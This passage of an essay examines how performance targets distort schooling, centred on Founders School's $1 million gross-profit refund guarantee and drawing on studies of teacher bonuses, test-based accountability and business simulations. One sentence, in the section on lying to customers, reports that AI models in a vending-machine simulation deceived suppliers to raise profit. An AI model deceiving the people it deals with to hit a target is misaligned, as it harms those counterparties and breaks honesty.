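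The most hopeful case is a randomised programme in India evaluated by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman. According to Glewwe and colleagues, its early results resembled theirs in some ways, since paying teachers for higher scores raised scores and led to more preparation sessions but did not improve attendance. But the Indian pupils also did better on unfamiliar questions designed to measure understanding, and in subjects for which their teachers earned no bonus. So rewarding one measure can also improve unrewarded learning. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the two kinds of teaching may have helped each other more than they competed. For example, a child who learns to read well in a rewarded lesson will probably follow a science textbook more easily.

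It is unclear why the two programmes differed. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that prizes for a whole school may encourage easy ways to raise the average, while a strong reward for each teacher's own results may give teachers a reason to teach better. Indian teachers may also have had better training. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple-choice and exam technique could have helped with those too. The Kenyan formula also made it unusually easy to gain by raising exam attendance, and a formula without that option might have led to more real teaching.

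For Founders School, the comparison makes it important to know the easiest way to raise profit. Exam technique won't get anyone to $1 million, so the size of the target may force the staff to teach something substantial. But introducing a student to a rich customer is quicker than teaching the student to find one, and a $600,000 refund is a much stronger reason to look for shortcuts than a tea set.

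### Which students get the help

The Kenyan prizes depended on averages, so any improvement counted, whichever pupil taking the exam made it. Many American school ratings have instead depended on how many students pass. No Child Left Behind, a 2001 federal law, required schools to report the share of students proficient in reading and math, and set sanctions for schools that persistently fell short.

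Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind by Design*, modelled what a school would do under such a rule. A student's score is

score = ability + extra help + noise

and the student passes if the score reaches a cutoff. Every student gets a minimum of teaching, which the district can enforce. Extra help costs the school the same for each student, and the school bears a penalty that grows with the number who fail.

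Suppose the noise in a student's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and extra help raises the expected score by 5 points. A student whose expected score is 5 points below the cutoff has a 31% chance of passing without the help and a 50% chance with it. For a student 30 points below, the help raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.6%, and for one 30 points above, it makes almost no difference. The same effort by the school therefore increases the chance of passing about 40 times as much for the student near the cutoff as for the one far below, although both would learn the same amount.

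Neal and Schanzenbach then looked at fifth graders in Chicago, where the district introduced ratings of this kind in 1996 and the federal law followed in 2002. For each reform, they compared students who took an exam just after it with students who had taken the same exam just before, when little depended on the results, and adjusted for each student's third-grade scores. After both reforms, students in the middle scored significantly higher than expected. Those at the bottom scored the same as expected or lower, and the evidence for those at the top was mixed. According to a summary of the study by ASCD, an association for educators, the federal law probably didn't help, and may have harmed, more than 25,000 Chicago students.

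The sixth graders' results make the explanation more convincing. These students also faced a much lower cutoff, which decided who had to attend summer school and perhaps repeat the grade, so even weak students had a target within reach. Their gains were generally larger, and the estimates for the weakest were never negative. Neal and Schanzenbach point out that a higher pass mark can put passing out of reach for more weak students, and so leave more of them without extra help. Case studies they cite found that teachers in Texas and Chicago deliberately chose whom to help based on whether passing was within reach.

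Test scores alone don't show whether students whose scores rose were better off. The best evidence on that comes from *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016), which followed nearly 900,000 Texas students who started high school in the second half of the 1990s. Nobody rated the schools on their students' adult earnings, so earnings could serve as a check on the scores.

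Texas rated each high school by the share of its tenth graders who passed the state exams, using the subject and group of students with the lowest pass rate. To avoid the bottom rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995 and 50% by 2000. Principals of schools that fell short could lose their jobs. Because the standard kept rising, the same school could be safe one year and at risk the next. Deming and colleagues compared students from these safe and at-risk years, adjusting for their backgrounds and eighth-grade scores.

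Students whose school was at risk were 0.8 percentage points more likely to pass the math exam on time. They also took more math courses, including some more advanced than the exam. They were 0.6 points more likely to attend a four-year college and about 0.4 points more likely to get a degree, and at 25 they earned around 1% more. These effects are small, but Deming and colleagues note that the rise in earnings is about what a student gains from a markedly better teacher. Nearly all of the benefit went to students who had started high school with low scores, and the pressure apparently got schools to teach them something that lasted.

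But test scores didn't improve at schools trying to reach the higher "Recognized" rating, which required a pass rate of 70% and later 80%. The lowest-scoring students took fewer math courses, were less likely to go to college and earned less at 25. Deming and colleagues found strong but not conclusive evidence that the schools had classified more of these students as needing special education, which excluded them from the pass rate.

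The same exam, in the same state and years, helped weak students at one threshold and harmed them at another, so it's hard to call high-stakes testing simply good or bad. I expect a threshold to help when a school can reach it by teaching the students who are behind, and to do harm when it's easier to remove them from the count. The exam tested math at roughly an eighth-grade level, so teaching basic math was a reasonable way for a school near the bottom to get more students to pass.

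The guarantee also has a cutoff, and it comes with a lot of individual help. Eliason told The OSVerse that the school will pay specialists, such as people who run advertising agencies, to work one-on-one with students when they need it. Suppose that in the spring of the final year a specialist has one free hour a week. One student has made $900,000, another has made $2 million, and a third has made $60,000 and is just starting to understand customers. The hour could save the school $600,000 only if it went to the first student, but it might teach the third student the most.

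The school may also be able to take students out of the count. Eliason mentioned that it assesses students each year, and that those who join as sophomores aren't covered. If a poor assessment can end a student's coverage, the staff would have an option somewhat like the one the Texas schools had. Otherwise, the school has to keep trying with everyone.

### Alpha's own targets

The rest of Alpha already uses numerical targets, mainly that students should learn twice as much as their peers in two hours of academics a day. Arshad reports that about half of the students up to eighth grade at Alpha's private campuses missed the goal in math, and about one in five missed it in reading. Of those who had scored at or below the national median in math in the autumn, only 37% met their growth goal by winter. Some of this group probably scored low in the autumn because they had a bad day, which would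 if anything make their growth look larger, so the shortfall seems real.

To tell whether a target did harm, we need to know what people gave up to meet it, since missing it isn't evidence of harm. Guides and parents told *Wired* that students worked late into the night to reach the school's goals, and one parent said this came with "stress and anxiety". If that was common, some of the learning that Alpha credits to two hours a day took longer, and the data may include the test progress but not the extra hours at home. Eliason, who points to Alpha's high test scores, takes a much more favourable view, and told The OSVerse that every student prefers two hours on a laptop to a day of classes.

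The closest match to the worked example comes from Houston, where two public schools are trying Alpha's software. The district's superintendent, Mike Miles, told *The New York Times* that students spent more time on the apps than planned, which cut into other activities. Miles still wants AI in the district's schools. Arshad gives no figures for the extra time and doesn't say what the students missed, so it's unclear whether they lost anything important. It's also unclear whether a target caused the extra time. Some students may need longer to finish the lessons, and the public schools don't offer the prizes that Alpha uses at its private campuses.

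Other targets at Alpha's high school are stranger, and most of the reporting on them comes from a critic, Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education and says he doesn't share Alpha's vision. His *SPECIAL REPORT* (Riley, 2026) collects students' public posts. According to these posts, new students spend eight weeks in a "boot camp", where each has to join X (formerly Twitter) and gain at least 100 "authentic" followers by early October. In another exercise, students sit in front of classmates and watch recorded criticism from their parents, and they pass only if their heart rate stays within 10% of its baseline. One student wrote that their hands shook for the rest of the afternoon.

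Riley says Alpha didn't answer his questions before he published. On the day Riley's report appeared, Price shared a website describing the boot camp, and Riley (2026) quotes it at length in *FOLLOW-UP REPORT*. The website lists 18 "life skills", including both exercises. So the evidence that the exercises exist no longer comes only from a critic, but the account of how they felt still relies on posts that Riley selected.

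Alpha's site defends the follower target by arguing that, without an objective outcome, a student could post every day to an account that only classmates follow, and a teacher could still decide that the student had done well. On the heart-rate exercise, it argues that if success depends on a teacher's judgement, "a student can always wonder whether they truly succeeded". It adds that most teenagers take criticism as a sign that something is uniquely wrong with them, and that the school deliberately chose parents to give the criticism. Students had read about how to get honest criticism from people who have a reason to be kind.

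Teachers can be lenient, and a shy student may well learn more from finding 100 willing strangers than from an encouraging comment. But both numbers are easy to reach in ways that teach very little. Riley counted 46 accounts on Alpha's list. If each belongs to a student and they all follow one another, every student has 45 followers before attracting any strangers. Someone would still have to judge whether those followers were "authentic", and the target was supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

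The heart-rate target seems worse. A student can keep calm by thinking about something else while a parent speaks. A nervous student could raise the limit by climbing some stairs before the baseline reading, since 10% above 90 beats a minute is 99, while 10% above 70 is only 77. A student who listens carefully and acts on the criticism would fail if their heart pounded. If the goal is to use criticism well, a better sign would be what the student changes the following week, though someone would have to judge that too.

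Eliason seems to recognise the problem in discussing Founders School, where students will also build an audience online. He told The OSVerse that thoughtful replies from smart adults are the sign of interesting ideas, and that engagement "in a negative, viral way" doesn't count. Such replies are much closer to what he wants students to learn than a follower count is, but they are also much harder to quantify.

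### When the number becomes the aim

In all of these cases, people could still know what they were neglecting. A teacher who drills multiple-choice questions may wish there were time for something better. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change. Someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming, enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and the simple version takes over their reasoning. For example, a person buys a fitness tracker to feel healthier and ends up caring mainly about the step count. A student who came to Founders School wanting to make something people love might leave wanting to make $1 million instead.

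Nguyen argues that values guide a particular person's life, and that people improve their values by noticing what turns out to be worthwhile for them. Many strangers have to be able to apply an institution's measure in the same way and compare the results, so it must leave out whatever depends on context or personal judgement. A person who adopts such a measure as their own value therefore gets an aim that suits the institution but may suit their own life badly. They are also less likely to notice the mismatch, because they now judge how their life is going by the same measure.

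The description of institutions seems right to me, and it fits the school's choice of gross profit well. The school needed a figure that parents and staff couldn't easily dispute. It could hardly have based a refund contract on what the student finds interesting or what the product does for its buyers.

Adopting the number may not always be a loss. Everyone gets most of their values from other people, and a 14-year-old's own values may be neither rich nor subtle. Numbers can also correct self-deception. Eliason says he spent a year as a student on a start-up and got good at pitch decks and networking events, but he doesn't think he won a single paying customer. When he finally saw that it wasn't working, he thought he could have found out about eleven months earlier, and a sales target would have helped him. He then wrote "$2,000" on a whiteboard as the next amount to earn and started looking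 for paid work. Nguyen worries about people who can no longer set a number aside. Eliason's case doesn't look like value capture, because he chose the number for a purpose and moved on once it had served that purpose.

A harder objection is that value capture can look the same as a sincere change of mind. If a teenager arrives wanting to write novels and leaves wanting to sell software, the school may have narrowed their values or helped them discover what they enjoy. I don't know of a clear way to tell which. If the graduate kept pursuing profit with little satisfaction and couldn't say what the money was for, that would be some evidence of capture.

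Psychologists have also studied whether rewards weaken people's interest in an activity for its own sake. In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens, which all of them already liked doing. A week or two later, with no reward on offer, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no certificate. Children who had received one as a surprise kept drawing as much as before, so the loss of interest seemed to come from drawing in order to get the reward.

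In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that expected, tangible rewards generally reduced people's later interest in a task, while praise tended to increase it. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had disputed this reading, and later work by Cameron and colleagues found the harm mainly in tasks that people already enjoyed. Most of these experiments were short. The economist Roland Fryer ran large trials in American schools, including one that paid second graders in Dallas $2 for each book they read, and found little sign that the payments had reduced the children's own motivation.

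None of this measures value capture directly, since a person can lose interest in drawing without coming to care about certificates. It does suggest which students may be at greater risk. Alpha rewards students for finishing their academics with prizes and with afternoons of things they like more, and a child who finds math dull may have little interest to lose. Founders School admits teenagers who already love building businesses, so the danger to their enthusiasm may be greater. But profit is part of running a business, unlike an arbitrary prize such as a certificate, and it gives founders useful information about whether people want what they sell.

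The guarantee also doesn't pay students for success, so any pressure on them has to come from what the adults expect. Eliason told The OSVerse that the guarantee is "first and foremost an offer to the parents", and that the school doesn't want it to put unpleasant pressure on students. The couple of parents who asked to opt out were evidently not convinced. But opting out changes only the contract, and their child would still spend every afternoon with staff who need the other students to reach $1 million, at a school famous mainly for that number.

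## What profit shows about learning

The people who run Founders School accept this pressure because they think profit is better evidence of learning than anything an ordinary school measures. They argue that strangers pay only for things they value, and that making and selling such things takes real skills. They also think profit is harder to fake than a grade, because a student may be able to charm a teacher but can't charm hundreds of strangers into paying.

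Eliason remembers no paying customers for his student start-up, which makes it a good example in favour of using profit as a measure. He told The OSVerse that he won a competition in Pittsburgh with the idea, joined a local accelerator (a programme that gives new companies money and advice), and later raised more money from a Pennsylvania fund meant to create jobs. He thinks the investors trusted him partly because he went to Carnegie Mellon. A monthly profit figure would have been a more accurate measure of the start-up than the judgments of the competition judges, the accelerator and the fund.

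He has a similar complaint about FBLA and DECA, two American organisations for students interested in business. He told Jorgenson that their competitions and business plans amount to "playing entrepreneurship". A judge can admire a plan for a product nobody wants.

### Why strangers pay

People mostly pay for what they value, but they decide based on what they know at the time. Some adults hired an Alpha student to explain OpenClaw because they didn't understand it, so they had little basis for judging how well the student did. Their later referrals are better evidence than the first payment because by then they had seen the work.

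People also pay for reasons that have little to do with the product. Someone who buys a bottle of water from a 14-year-old on a pier may mainly want to encourage the student. The student may have learned to approach strangers, but the same pitch would probably earn a 25-year-old less.

The school knows that some customers count for less than others. Its admissions challenge gives applicants two weeks to develop an idea, build a basic version and try to sell it to at least 20 people who aren't friends or relatives. One applicant, struggling to make sales, got a mailing list for his own entire school and pitched his app to everyone on it. He was sent to the dean's office. Eliason was delighted and said this was the kind of commitment he was looking for. The episode shows persistence, but any sales would reflect the mailing list as much as the app.

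A rule against selling to relatives matters even more once there is a profit target. Suppose a parent pays their own child $100,000 for business advice. The advice has no direct costs, so the child's gross profit rises by the full $100,000, and apart from tax the money never leaves the household. For a rich family, this is much easier than faking an SAT score. The risk of losing the refund may deter some parents, but others may care more about their child's pride or college application.

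### What the money says about skill

Eliason's career shows how poorly the money someone earns can match what they learn while earning it. Near the end of college, after his start-up failed, he spent two months writing articles on his own blog to teach himself marketing. He then asked two companies he admired for freelance work, and one, Zapier, agreed to pay him $150 an article. He wrote 12 to 14 articles a month, earning about $2,000 a month. He regards this as one of the more entrepreneurial things he did, and the skill led to a marketing agency that took in a few million dollars a year.

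Much later, he launched a course on building software with AI. It brought in about $250,000 in a weekend and about $500,000 over the year, with very little further work. He says he got the timing right and then let the opportunity go. "The issue for me is that it's worked," he told The OSVerse. A run of quick successes like this one had let him avoid committing to anything bigger, partly because he was afraid of failing at it.

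The weekend earned more profit than ten years of the freelance work. It relied on skills he had spent years building, in writing, teaching and attracting an audience. The sales reflected those existing skills but didn't show how much he learned from making them. If anything, they hid a weakness that he only later decided to fix.

A school needs to distinguish how much profit students make from how much they learn. A student who arrives at Founders School knowing nothing could make $100,000 and learn far more than one who arrives already good at selling and makes $1 million.

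### Choosing which profit to count

The school still had to decide what "a million dollars" would mean. Eliason told The OSVerse that the school rejected three measures because of what each might encourage people to do, then chose a fourth.

*Valuation* is what the whole company is supposedly worth. If an uncle buys 1% of a student's company for $10,000, the implied valuation is $1 million, even if the company has never sold anything. Eliason rejected valuation as a target because students could reach it without learning.

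*Revenue* is total sales. A student who bought headphones for $50 and sold them for $40 would reach $1 million in revenue after 25,000 pairs, but would have lost $250,000. Eliason gave the example of a student whose parents pay for $10 million of advertising to produce $1 million in sales.

*Net profit* is what remains after all costs. It deals with both of those cases, but Eliason feared that this measure would lead staff to discourage hiring, advertising and new stock. He was right about hiring and advertising, which usually cost money before they bring any in. Whether he was right about stock depends on the accounting. Under standard rules, unsold goods are an asset, so ordering more lowers net profit only if they later lose value. But a school that looked only at the cash left in the bank would discourage the order.

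The school settled on *gross profit*, then decided to subtract advertising too. Otherwise, the student with the $10 million advertising budget could still do well. If the goods cost 30 cents per dollar of sales, the student's gross profit would be $700,000, even though the business had lost $9.3 million.

The choice makes a large difference even for a sensible business. Suppose a student sells $400,000 of goods in a year and spends $120,000 on the goods, $80,000 on advertising, and $150,000 on staff and other costs. The last column shows the total if every year were the same.

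| Measure | Calculation | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales | $400,000 | $1.6 million |
| Gross profit | Sales − goods | $280,000 | $1.12 million |
| The school's version | Sales − goods − advertising | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Net profit before tax | Sales − all costs | $50,000 | $200,000 |

This student would reach $1 million by revenue or ordinary gross profit, but not by the school's version of gross profit or by net profit, even though the student learned the same things in each case.

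The full accounts are more informative than any one row. They show that customers will pay far more than the goods cost, and that staff and other costs use up three-quarters of the $200,000 left after advertising. A mentor would want to know why. But another student could have the same $200,000 left with no staff, and both businesses would count the same under the guarantee.

Leaving out staff costs also replaces the distortion Eliason wanted to avoid with a new one. Suppose the student pays a salesperson $60,000 who brings in $40,000 of gross profit. The business is $20,000 worse off, but the school's figure rises by $40,000. Parents could therefore raise the figure by paying for a sales team, even though paying for advertising would no longer work.

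It is also not entirely clear which staff costs the school leaves out. Eliason said it would count "a certain amount of cost of goods sold", which normally includes the wages of people who make the product. If $60,000 of the student's staff costs went to such people, the usual accounting rules would reduce the school's figure from $200,000 to $140,000. Over four years, the difference would be $240,000.

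Gross profit also favours products that cost little to supply. A student who sells an app might keep 95 cents of every dollar in sales, and would need sales of about $1.05 million to reach the target before advertising costs. A student who resells trainers and keeps 20 cents would need $5 million. The reseller might finish far behind despite learning more about suppliers, stock and cash.

### What the accounts leave out

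Even honest accounts don't show who did the work. Founders School plans to give its students an unusual amount of help, and much of it would raise their profits without appearing as a cost.

Eliason told Jorgenson that he and Liemandt would promote students' businesses online and that the school would make videos about them, giving students a kind of "marketing arm". Tuition would also pay for AI tools and outside experts. For example, the school might hire an Amazon executive for a week to help a student with a supply problem. Jorgenson said that much of the tuition would come back to the student as value added to the business, and Eliason agreed.

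Much of the student's $200,000 on the school's measure could come from other people's help, even if nobody lied and the accounts included every sale. If relatives bought $50,000 of the goods, which had cost $15,000, the figure without them would be $165,000. If posts by the school also brought in customers whom the student would otherwise have spent $40,000 on advertising to reach, the figure without that help would be $125,000. If a mentor's introduction led to another $60,000 of sales, on goods that had cost $18,000, taking those out as well would leave $83,000.

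The student deserves credit for more than the $83,000. Founders routinely use contacts and advisers, and a student who serves an introduced client well has done something worthwhile. But help that comes with a place at the school may disappear at graduation, so in judging what the student can do, it matters whether they could find the next client themselves.

AI makes it harder to judge learning by profit. Eliason complains of people who use AI to produce a document and then can't answer questions about it. A student could similarly run a profitable business by having AI write the software, advertisements and replies to customers. Profit alone wouldn't show whether the student understood any of it. The school plans to check students' knowledge of a subject before they start a business, which would be a more direct test.

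Parents will always be involved, because minors can't open business bank accounts or sign the legal forms themselves. This is one reason Eliason expects to steer students towards software and e-commerce. He would prefer ideas that can reach $1 million without employees, and his example of what to avoid is a dog-waste collection service with minimum-wage staff. The legal reasons are good, and he also said he would love to see a 16-year-old in charge of ten adults. But a student who follows his advice will get little practice at hiring or managing people, and this could easily go unnoticed if the profit is high.

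He also dislikes what he calls "extraction entrepreneurship", such as copying an app that is popular that week and trying to make $10,000 a month from it. Yet a student who earned that much for four years would take in $480,000. If costs were negligible, that would be nearly half of what the guarantee requires. Those dollars would count as much toward the guarantee as dollars from a business the student understood and cared about.

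### Do the highest earners learn the most?

The first lessons that Eliason described to Jorgenson resemble a business game. Students would get a fixed budget, choose goods to sell, report their profits and margins every week, and see their rank on a leaderboard. Business schools have used computer games like this for decades, and researchers have tested whether the players who make the most money also learn the most.

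In *The Relationship Between Total Enterprise Simulation Performance and Learning*, Washbush and Gosenpud (1993) studied students in a required business course at the University of Wisconsin–Whitewater. The students ran competing companies in a game called Micromatic for 9 to 13 simulated quarters. They took matching exams at the start and end of the semester, with questions about the kinds of decisions that came up in the game. Washbush and Gosenpud measured learning by the increase in each student's score.

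Students did learn, but those whose companies did better didn't learn more. They tended to learn slightly less, though the tendency wasn't statistically significant. Washbush and Gosenpud suspected that students learned from struggling to hold or improve their position. A team that finds a good strategy early, perhaps by luck, can repeat it for the rest of the game, while a team in trouble has to work out what is wrong. But trouble alone didn't seem to be enough, since the students who learned least were in teams that had fallen in the rankings.

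Washbush and Gosenpud concluded that teachers who want grades to reflect only learning shouldn't base them on standings in the game. They thought such grades could still be valid for other purposes, because employers judge real managers by results and seldom by how much they have learned.

Jerry Gosenpud, who later published as Jerry Gosen, continued this work with John Washbush for years. *An Exploration of Game-Derived Learning in Total Enterprise Simulations* (Washbush and Gosen, 2001) reported a series of studies, which again found that students learned from the game but that learning didn't vary with performance. Later work in the series also found no correlation between struggle and learning. There was some evidence that students learned more when they thought their team was well organised.

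These results may understate the link. Washbush and Gosenpud admitted that their exams were only marginally reliable, and an unreliable test makes any correlation look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the exam × reliability of the game result)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, and the reliabilities are 0.4 for gains on the exam and 0.6 for results in the game. The expected correlation is then 0.5 × √0.24, or about 0.24, and a study of 40 students would often fail to detect it. Repeating the study many times would reduce the role of chance, but the exam's low reliability would still lower the correlation.

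Gosenpud and Washbush (2010) later found some evidence of a link between learning and performance. In *The Relationship Between Learning and Performance in a Total Enterprise Simulation*, they studied 28 students who played as individuals for 16 quarters. After the twelfth quarter, each student had to hand in a paper explaining why they had done well or badly. One of the researchers, who didn't know the class, marked copies in which references to the students' results had been whited out. The correlation between the mark and performance in the game was 0.387.

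That is a moderate link, and with so few students it is very uncertain. A standard calculation gives a range from almost zero to about 0.66. The performance grades also included some credit for improvement, which would favour students who had learned. The only marker used different criteria from the ones the students had been given.

Of the ten students who did worst in the game, eight got 2 or less out of 10 for their papers, while only five of the ten who did best got 5 or more. So in this small class, a poor result was a fairly good sign that a student didn't understand the game, but a good result was much weaker evidence that they did. If the same is true at Founders School, the staff should give low profits more weight than high profits when judging what students have learned.

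Gosenpud and Washbush also reviewed earlier work and found mixed results. In one study, performance correlated with only two of seven measures of learning. Another found that the best performers learned the most, but it relied on players' own accounts of how their team gathered and used information. In some studies, grading may also have hidden a real link, because students who were winning had less reason to study for the exam, while those who were losing needed a good mark to rescue their grade.

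The results may conflict partly because the 1993 study measured improvement, while the 2010 study measured what students understood late in the game. If one student's exam score rises from 80 to 85 and another's rises from 40 to 65, the first still understands more and will probably make more money in the game, but the second has improved five times as much. Profit could therefore be a reasonable guide to what students currently understand but a poor guide to how much the course taught them.

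Business games are in some ways a favourable test of profit as a measure of learning, since players can't sell to their parents and their companies compete in the same market. But the games are narrow, and a few months of quarterly decisions on a computer may teach much less than four years with real customers. An exam may also miss most of what students learn from either. *Business Simulation Games for the Development of Decision Making* (2025), a systematic review, starts from the common view that such games are useful for teaching, which can be true even if the final standings are a poor measure of who learned the most.

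### Whether courses work

Eliason doubts that other entrepreneurship programmes teach much. He told The OSVerse that no undergraduate degree in the subject is worth it. Jared Friedman of Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups, calls the typical college course "a cheap facsimile" because it teaches a fixed method and start-ups don't follow one (Fore, 2025, *Tech CEO slams college entrepreneurship programs for ‘teaching you to lie’*).

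Both men work for organisations that offer an alternative, and successful founders' low opinion of courses doesn't show how students would have done without them. Economists have evaluated entrepreneurship courses by comparing people who took them with similar people who didn't. This can show whether a course helps, but not whether a student's profit reflects how much that student learned. Suppose a school awards places by lottery, and the students who win places later make $30,000 on average while those who miss out make $20,000. The course seems to have added $10,000. If one of its students made $400,000, the comparison wouldn't show that this student had learned more than the others, because they might all have learned the same amount and differed only in luck.

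For the same reason, a trial should test skills as well as measure profits. If profits rose but skills didn't, the extra money might have come from contacts made through the course. If skills improved without raising profits, the course might have taught the wrong ones, or the businesses might not have had enough time to benefit.

People who choose founders for a living don't seem to rely on early profit either. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, writes in *How Universities Should Prepare Founders* (2026) that the firm's partners look for people who are good at building things and do it habitually. They pay a lot of attention to applicants' projects and none to their grades. He agrees that a start-up's success depends on how much customers like its product, but he thinks the best preparation is to study a subject such as computer science or molecular biology and to work on projects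 that nobody has assigned.

Graham's reason is that the best ideas usually look so unpromising at first that anyone searching for a business would reject them. He gives the example of Facebook, which began as a student directory. A Founders School student who needed to make $250,000 a year might sensibly drop such a project in the first month. But Graham is arguing from companies that became famous, and most odd student projects presumably lead to nothing. He also accepts that many students would waste the free time he wants universities to give them. A sales target might do those students more good than freedom.

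### Five dollars and two hours

Profit can also be useful in teaching without measuring what each student learned. Tina Seelig, who teaches entrepreneurship at Stanford, has set an exercise in which each team of students gets $5 and two hours to make as much money as it can. The teams then tell the class what they did.

Of three hypothetical teams, one sells lemonade and makes $60. Another makes $500 when a member's aunt, who runs a company, pays for an hour of ideas. The third offers to deliver meals to students in the library and makes nothing, but it asks everyone who refuses why and finds that they wanted an excuse to leave the library. The second team made the most money, but the third may have learned the most about customers.

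In the presentations, the class would find out about the aunt and the library. The money gives each team a reason to try something and quickly shows them whether it worked, but their explanation shows what they learned. Very little depends on the total, so a team has no strong reason to call an aunt.

The exercise also gives every team the same money and time, which makes the results easier to compare than those of Founders School students, who may start with very different amounts of family money. It can't equalise the teams' contacts, however. Two hours is also so short that the weather could decide the lemonade team's result, and it would therefore be a mistake to grade students on one afternoon's takings.

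If the school promised to refund $600,000 to any team that made less than $500, someone would soon be calling relatives on the students' behalf to increase sales. The exercise would be the same, but the class would learn much less from the total.

### Lying to investors and customers

According to Fore, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, told an audience of students in 2025 that some college programmes "are teaching you to lie" to investors. He linked this to an admiration for Sam Bankman-Fried and Elizabeth Holmes, two founders whose companies collapsed in fraud scandals, and warned the students that they could go to jail. He wouldn't name the programmes, so it's hard to tell whether he was describing a common practice or a few bad classes.

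Even so, the wrong target could encourage deception. A programme that boasts about how much its students raise from investors, or how highly investors value their companies, gives students a reason to exaggerate. Gross profit is a better target in this respect because investment doesn't count as sales. A student can't get closer to $1 million by deceiving an investor, except by spending the money on things the school doesn't subtract from revenue.

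But a student can get closer by deceiving customers. Suppose a student sells 2,000 bottles of a pill that supposedly improves concentration, at $50 each, and each bottle costs $5. Before advertising, the gross profit is $90,000, whether or not the pill works. If 800 customers later demand their money back, the profit falls to $50,000, but many people never bother to complain about a $50 purchase. Deceiving suppliers, as the AI models in the vending-machine simulation did, also works, because every dollar a business avoids paying for its stock adds a dollar to gross profit.

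Eliason clearly doesn't want students to behave this way. The sales figures would be the same whether or not the pill had done the customers any good, but a teacher could find out by talking to them.

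## Paying schools by what their students earn

A teacher who talks to a student's customers can learn a lot about that one business. The people who pay for schools usually see a much cruder measure, such as the share of students who reached a certain income. That share depends on both what the school did for its students and who they were when they arrived.

### Outcome and impact

Suppose 80% of students at School X make $1 million by graduation, and 75% would have done so without the school. At School Y, 30% make $1 million, and 5% would have done so without the school. The last column shows how much of a $600,000 tuition each school would keep, on average, if it offered the Founders School guarantee.

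| School | Succeed | Would have succeeded anyway | Difference | Tuition kept per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 75% | 5 points | $480,000 |
| Y | 30% | 5% | 25 points | $180,000 |

An *outcome* is how students fare after a programme, whatever the cause. *Impact* is the difference between how they fare and how they would have fared without the programme. X has the better outcome, but Y changes the outcome for five times as many students. The guarantee pays for outcomes, so X would keep $300,000 more per student than Y.

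Nobody can observe the third column directly, because a student can't both attend a school and not attend it. A lottery for places would let a school estimate it for a group, but few schools hold one, so parents normally see only the second column.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, write the same idea as

impact = Y₁ − Y₀

where Y₁ is what a person earns after the programme and Y₀ is what that person would have earned without it. A programme that gets paid for a high Y₁ does equally well out of people with a high Y₀ and people whom it helps a lot. *Creaming* means raising measured success by admitting people who would have succeeded anyway. Heckman and colleagues point out that it isn't always wasteful. If the strongest applicants also gain the most, a programme that picks them will have a larger total impact than one that doesn't. Whether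 they do gain the most is something to find out case by case.

### The guarantee as a contract

If p is the chance that a student reaches $1 million, the school can expect to keep

$600,000 × p

from that student. Ten extra points of probability are therefore worth $60,000, and it makes no difference to the school's accounts where they come from.

Better teaching is one source, but it is expensive. Maddock reports that the school advertised for an "elite guide" at $200,000 a year, or $800,000 over four years. To earn that back through smaller refunds alone, the guide would have to add ten points to the chances of 14 students, more students than Eliason expected in the whole first class. Choosing an applicant whose chances are already ten points higher costs almost nothing.

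The school can also steer students towards safer businesses. A student might be choosing between an online shop with a 60% chance of just reaching the target and a new product with a 15% chance of making $10 million. If either fails, it makes nothing. The product would make $1.5 million on average and the shop about $600,000. But the shop is 45 percentage points more likely to reach the target, so the school can expect to keep $270,000 more if the student picks it.

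Late in the final year, the same contract can reward the school when a student takes reckless risks. If a student is certain to finish with $700,000, the school will have to give a full refund. If the student staked most of that money on a campaign with a 20% chance of reaching the target, the school could expect to keep $120,000 on average. The student would bear most of the loss if the campaign failed.

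These sums probably exaggerate the pressure. Maddock puts Liemandt's fortune at $6.6 billion, and refunding a whole class of 12 would cost $7.2 million, about 0.1% of that. The guarantee also brings the school publicity, even when it has to pay out. Eliason told The OSVerse that it is "the only reason anybody's talking about this". But the staff would be very embarrassed if most of the first class fell short, so they have reasons to care about p regardless of who pays the refunds.

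### Who gets in and who stays covered

Founders School doesn't ask applicants for a transcript. Eliason thinks grades reveal little, because nearly every student who joins Alpha has gaps of one to five years in some core subject. Applicants first write short answers about what they have done and the hardest thing they have attempted, then take on the two-week selling challenge. Some disappear at that point, which Eliason says "tells us everything".

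They also take the CCAT, a 15-minute test with 50 questions on math, reading and spatial reasoning that Eliason likens to an IQ test. Alpha gives it to all its employees and hires nobody below the 85th percentile. Part of the reason for using it on students was that admissions opened in May for a September start, and Eliason didn't want to make families arrange a longer exam.

A two-week test of selling to strangers is probably a good way to find teenagers who will do well in a school for entrepreneurs. For the same reason, it will find teenagers who would have done fairly well elsewhere. Eliason makes this argument about Stanford. Asked why people expect its students to found large companies, he listed "the selection effects" first, then the network, and then maybe a couple of classes. If Founders School's graduates succeed, sceptics will credit selection there too, and he won't have much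 of an answer unless he knows what happened to similar applicants who went elsewhere.

It is still reasonable for the school to select its students. A 14-year-old who hates selling would be miserable there for four years, and the school would be wrong to take the family's money. The only problem is that a success rate mixes the effect of how well the school chooses applicants with the effect of how well it teaches them.

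The school's exclusions can also change which students are counted, especially if a poor yearly assessment can end a student's coverage. Suppose that 12 students start, four lose their coverage after an assessment but stay at the school, and five of the other eight reach $1 million. The school could truthfully report that 63% of covered students succeeded. If none of the four reached $1 million, the success rate for all 12 would be 42%, and ending the four students' coverage would have saved the school $2.4 million.

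Eliason's reply, that the guarantee is a "forcing function", seems partly right. Other programmes owe nobody a refund when they fail, and when nobody knows how to teach something, getting people to try hard may matter more than the distortions the incentive causes. But to find out what works, a school has to find out how much difference its teaching makes, and the guarantee doesn't require that. If ten of 12 carefully chosen students succeed, the staff will naturally credit whatever they taught, but they could be completely wrong and still owe only two refunds.

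### Lambda School and the sale of its graduates' debts

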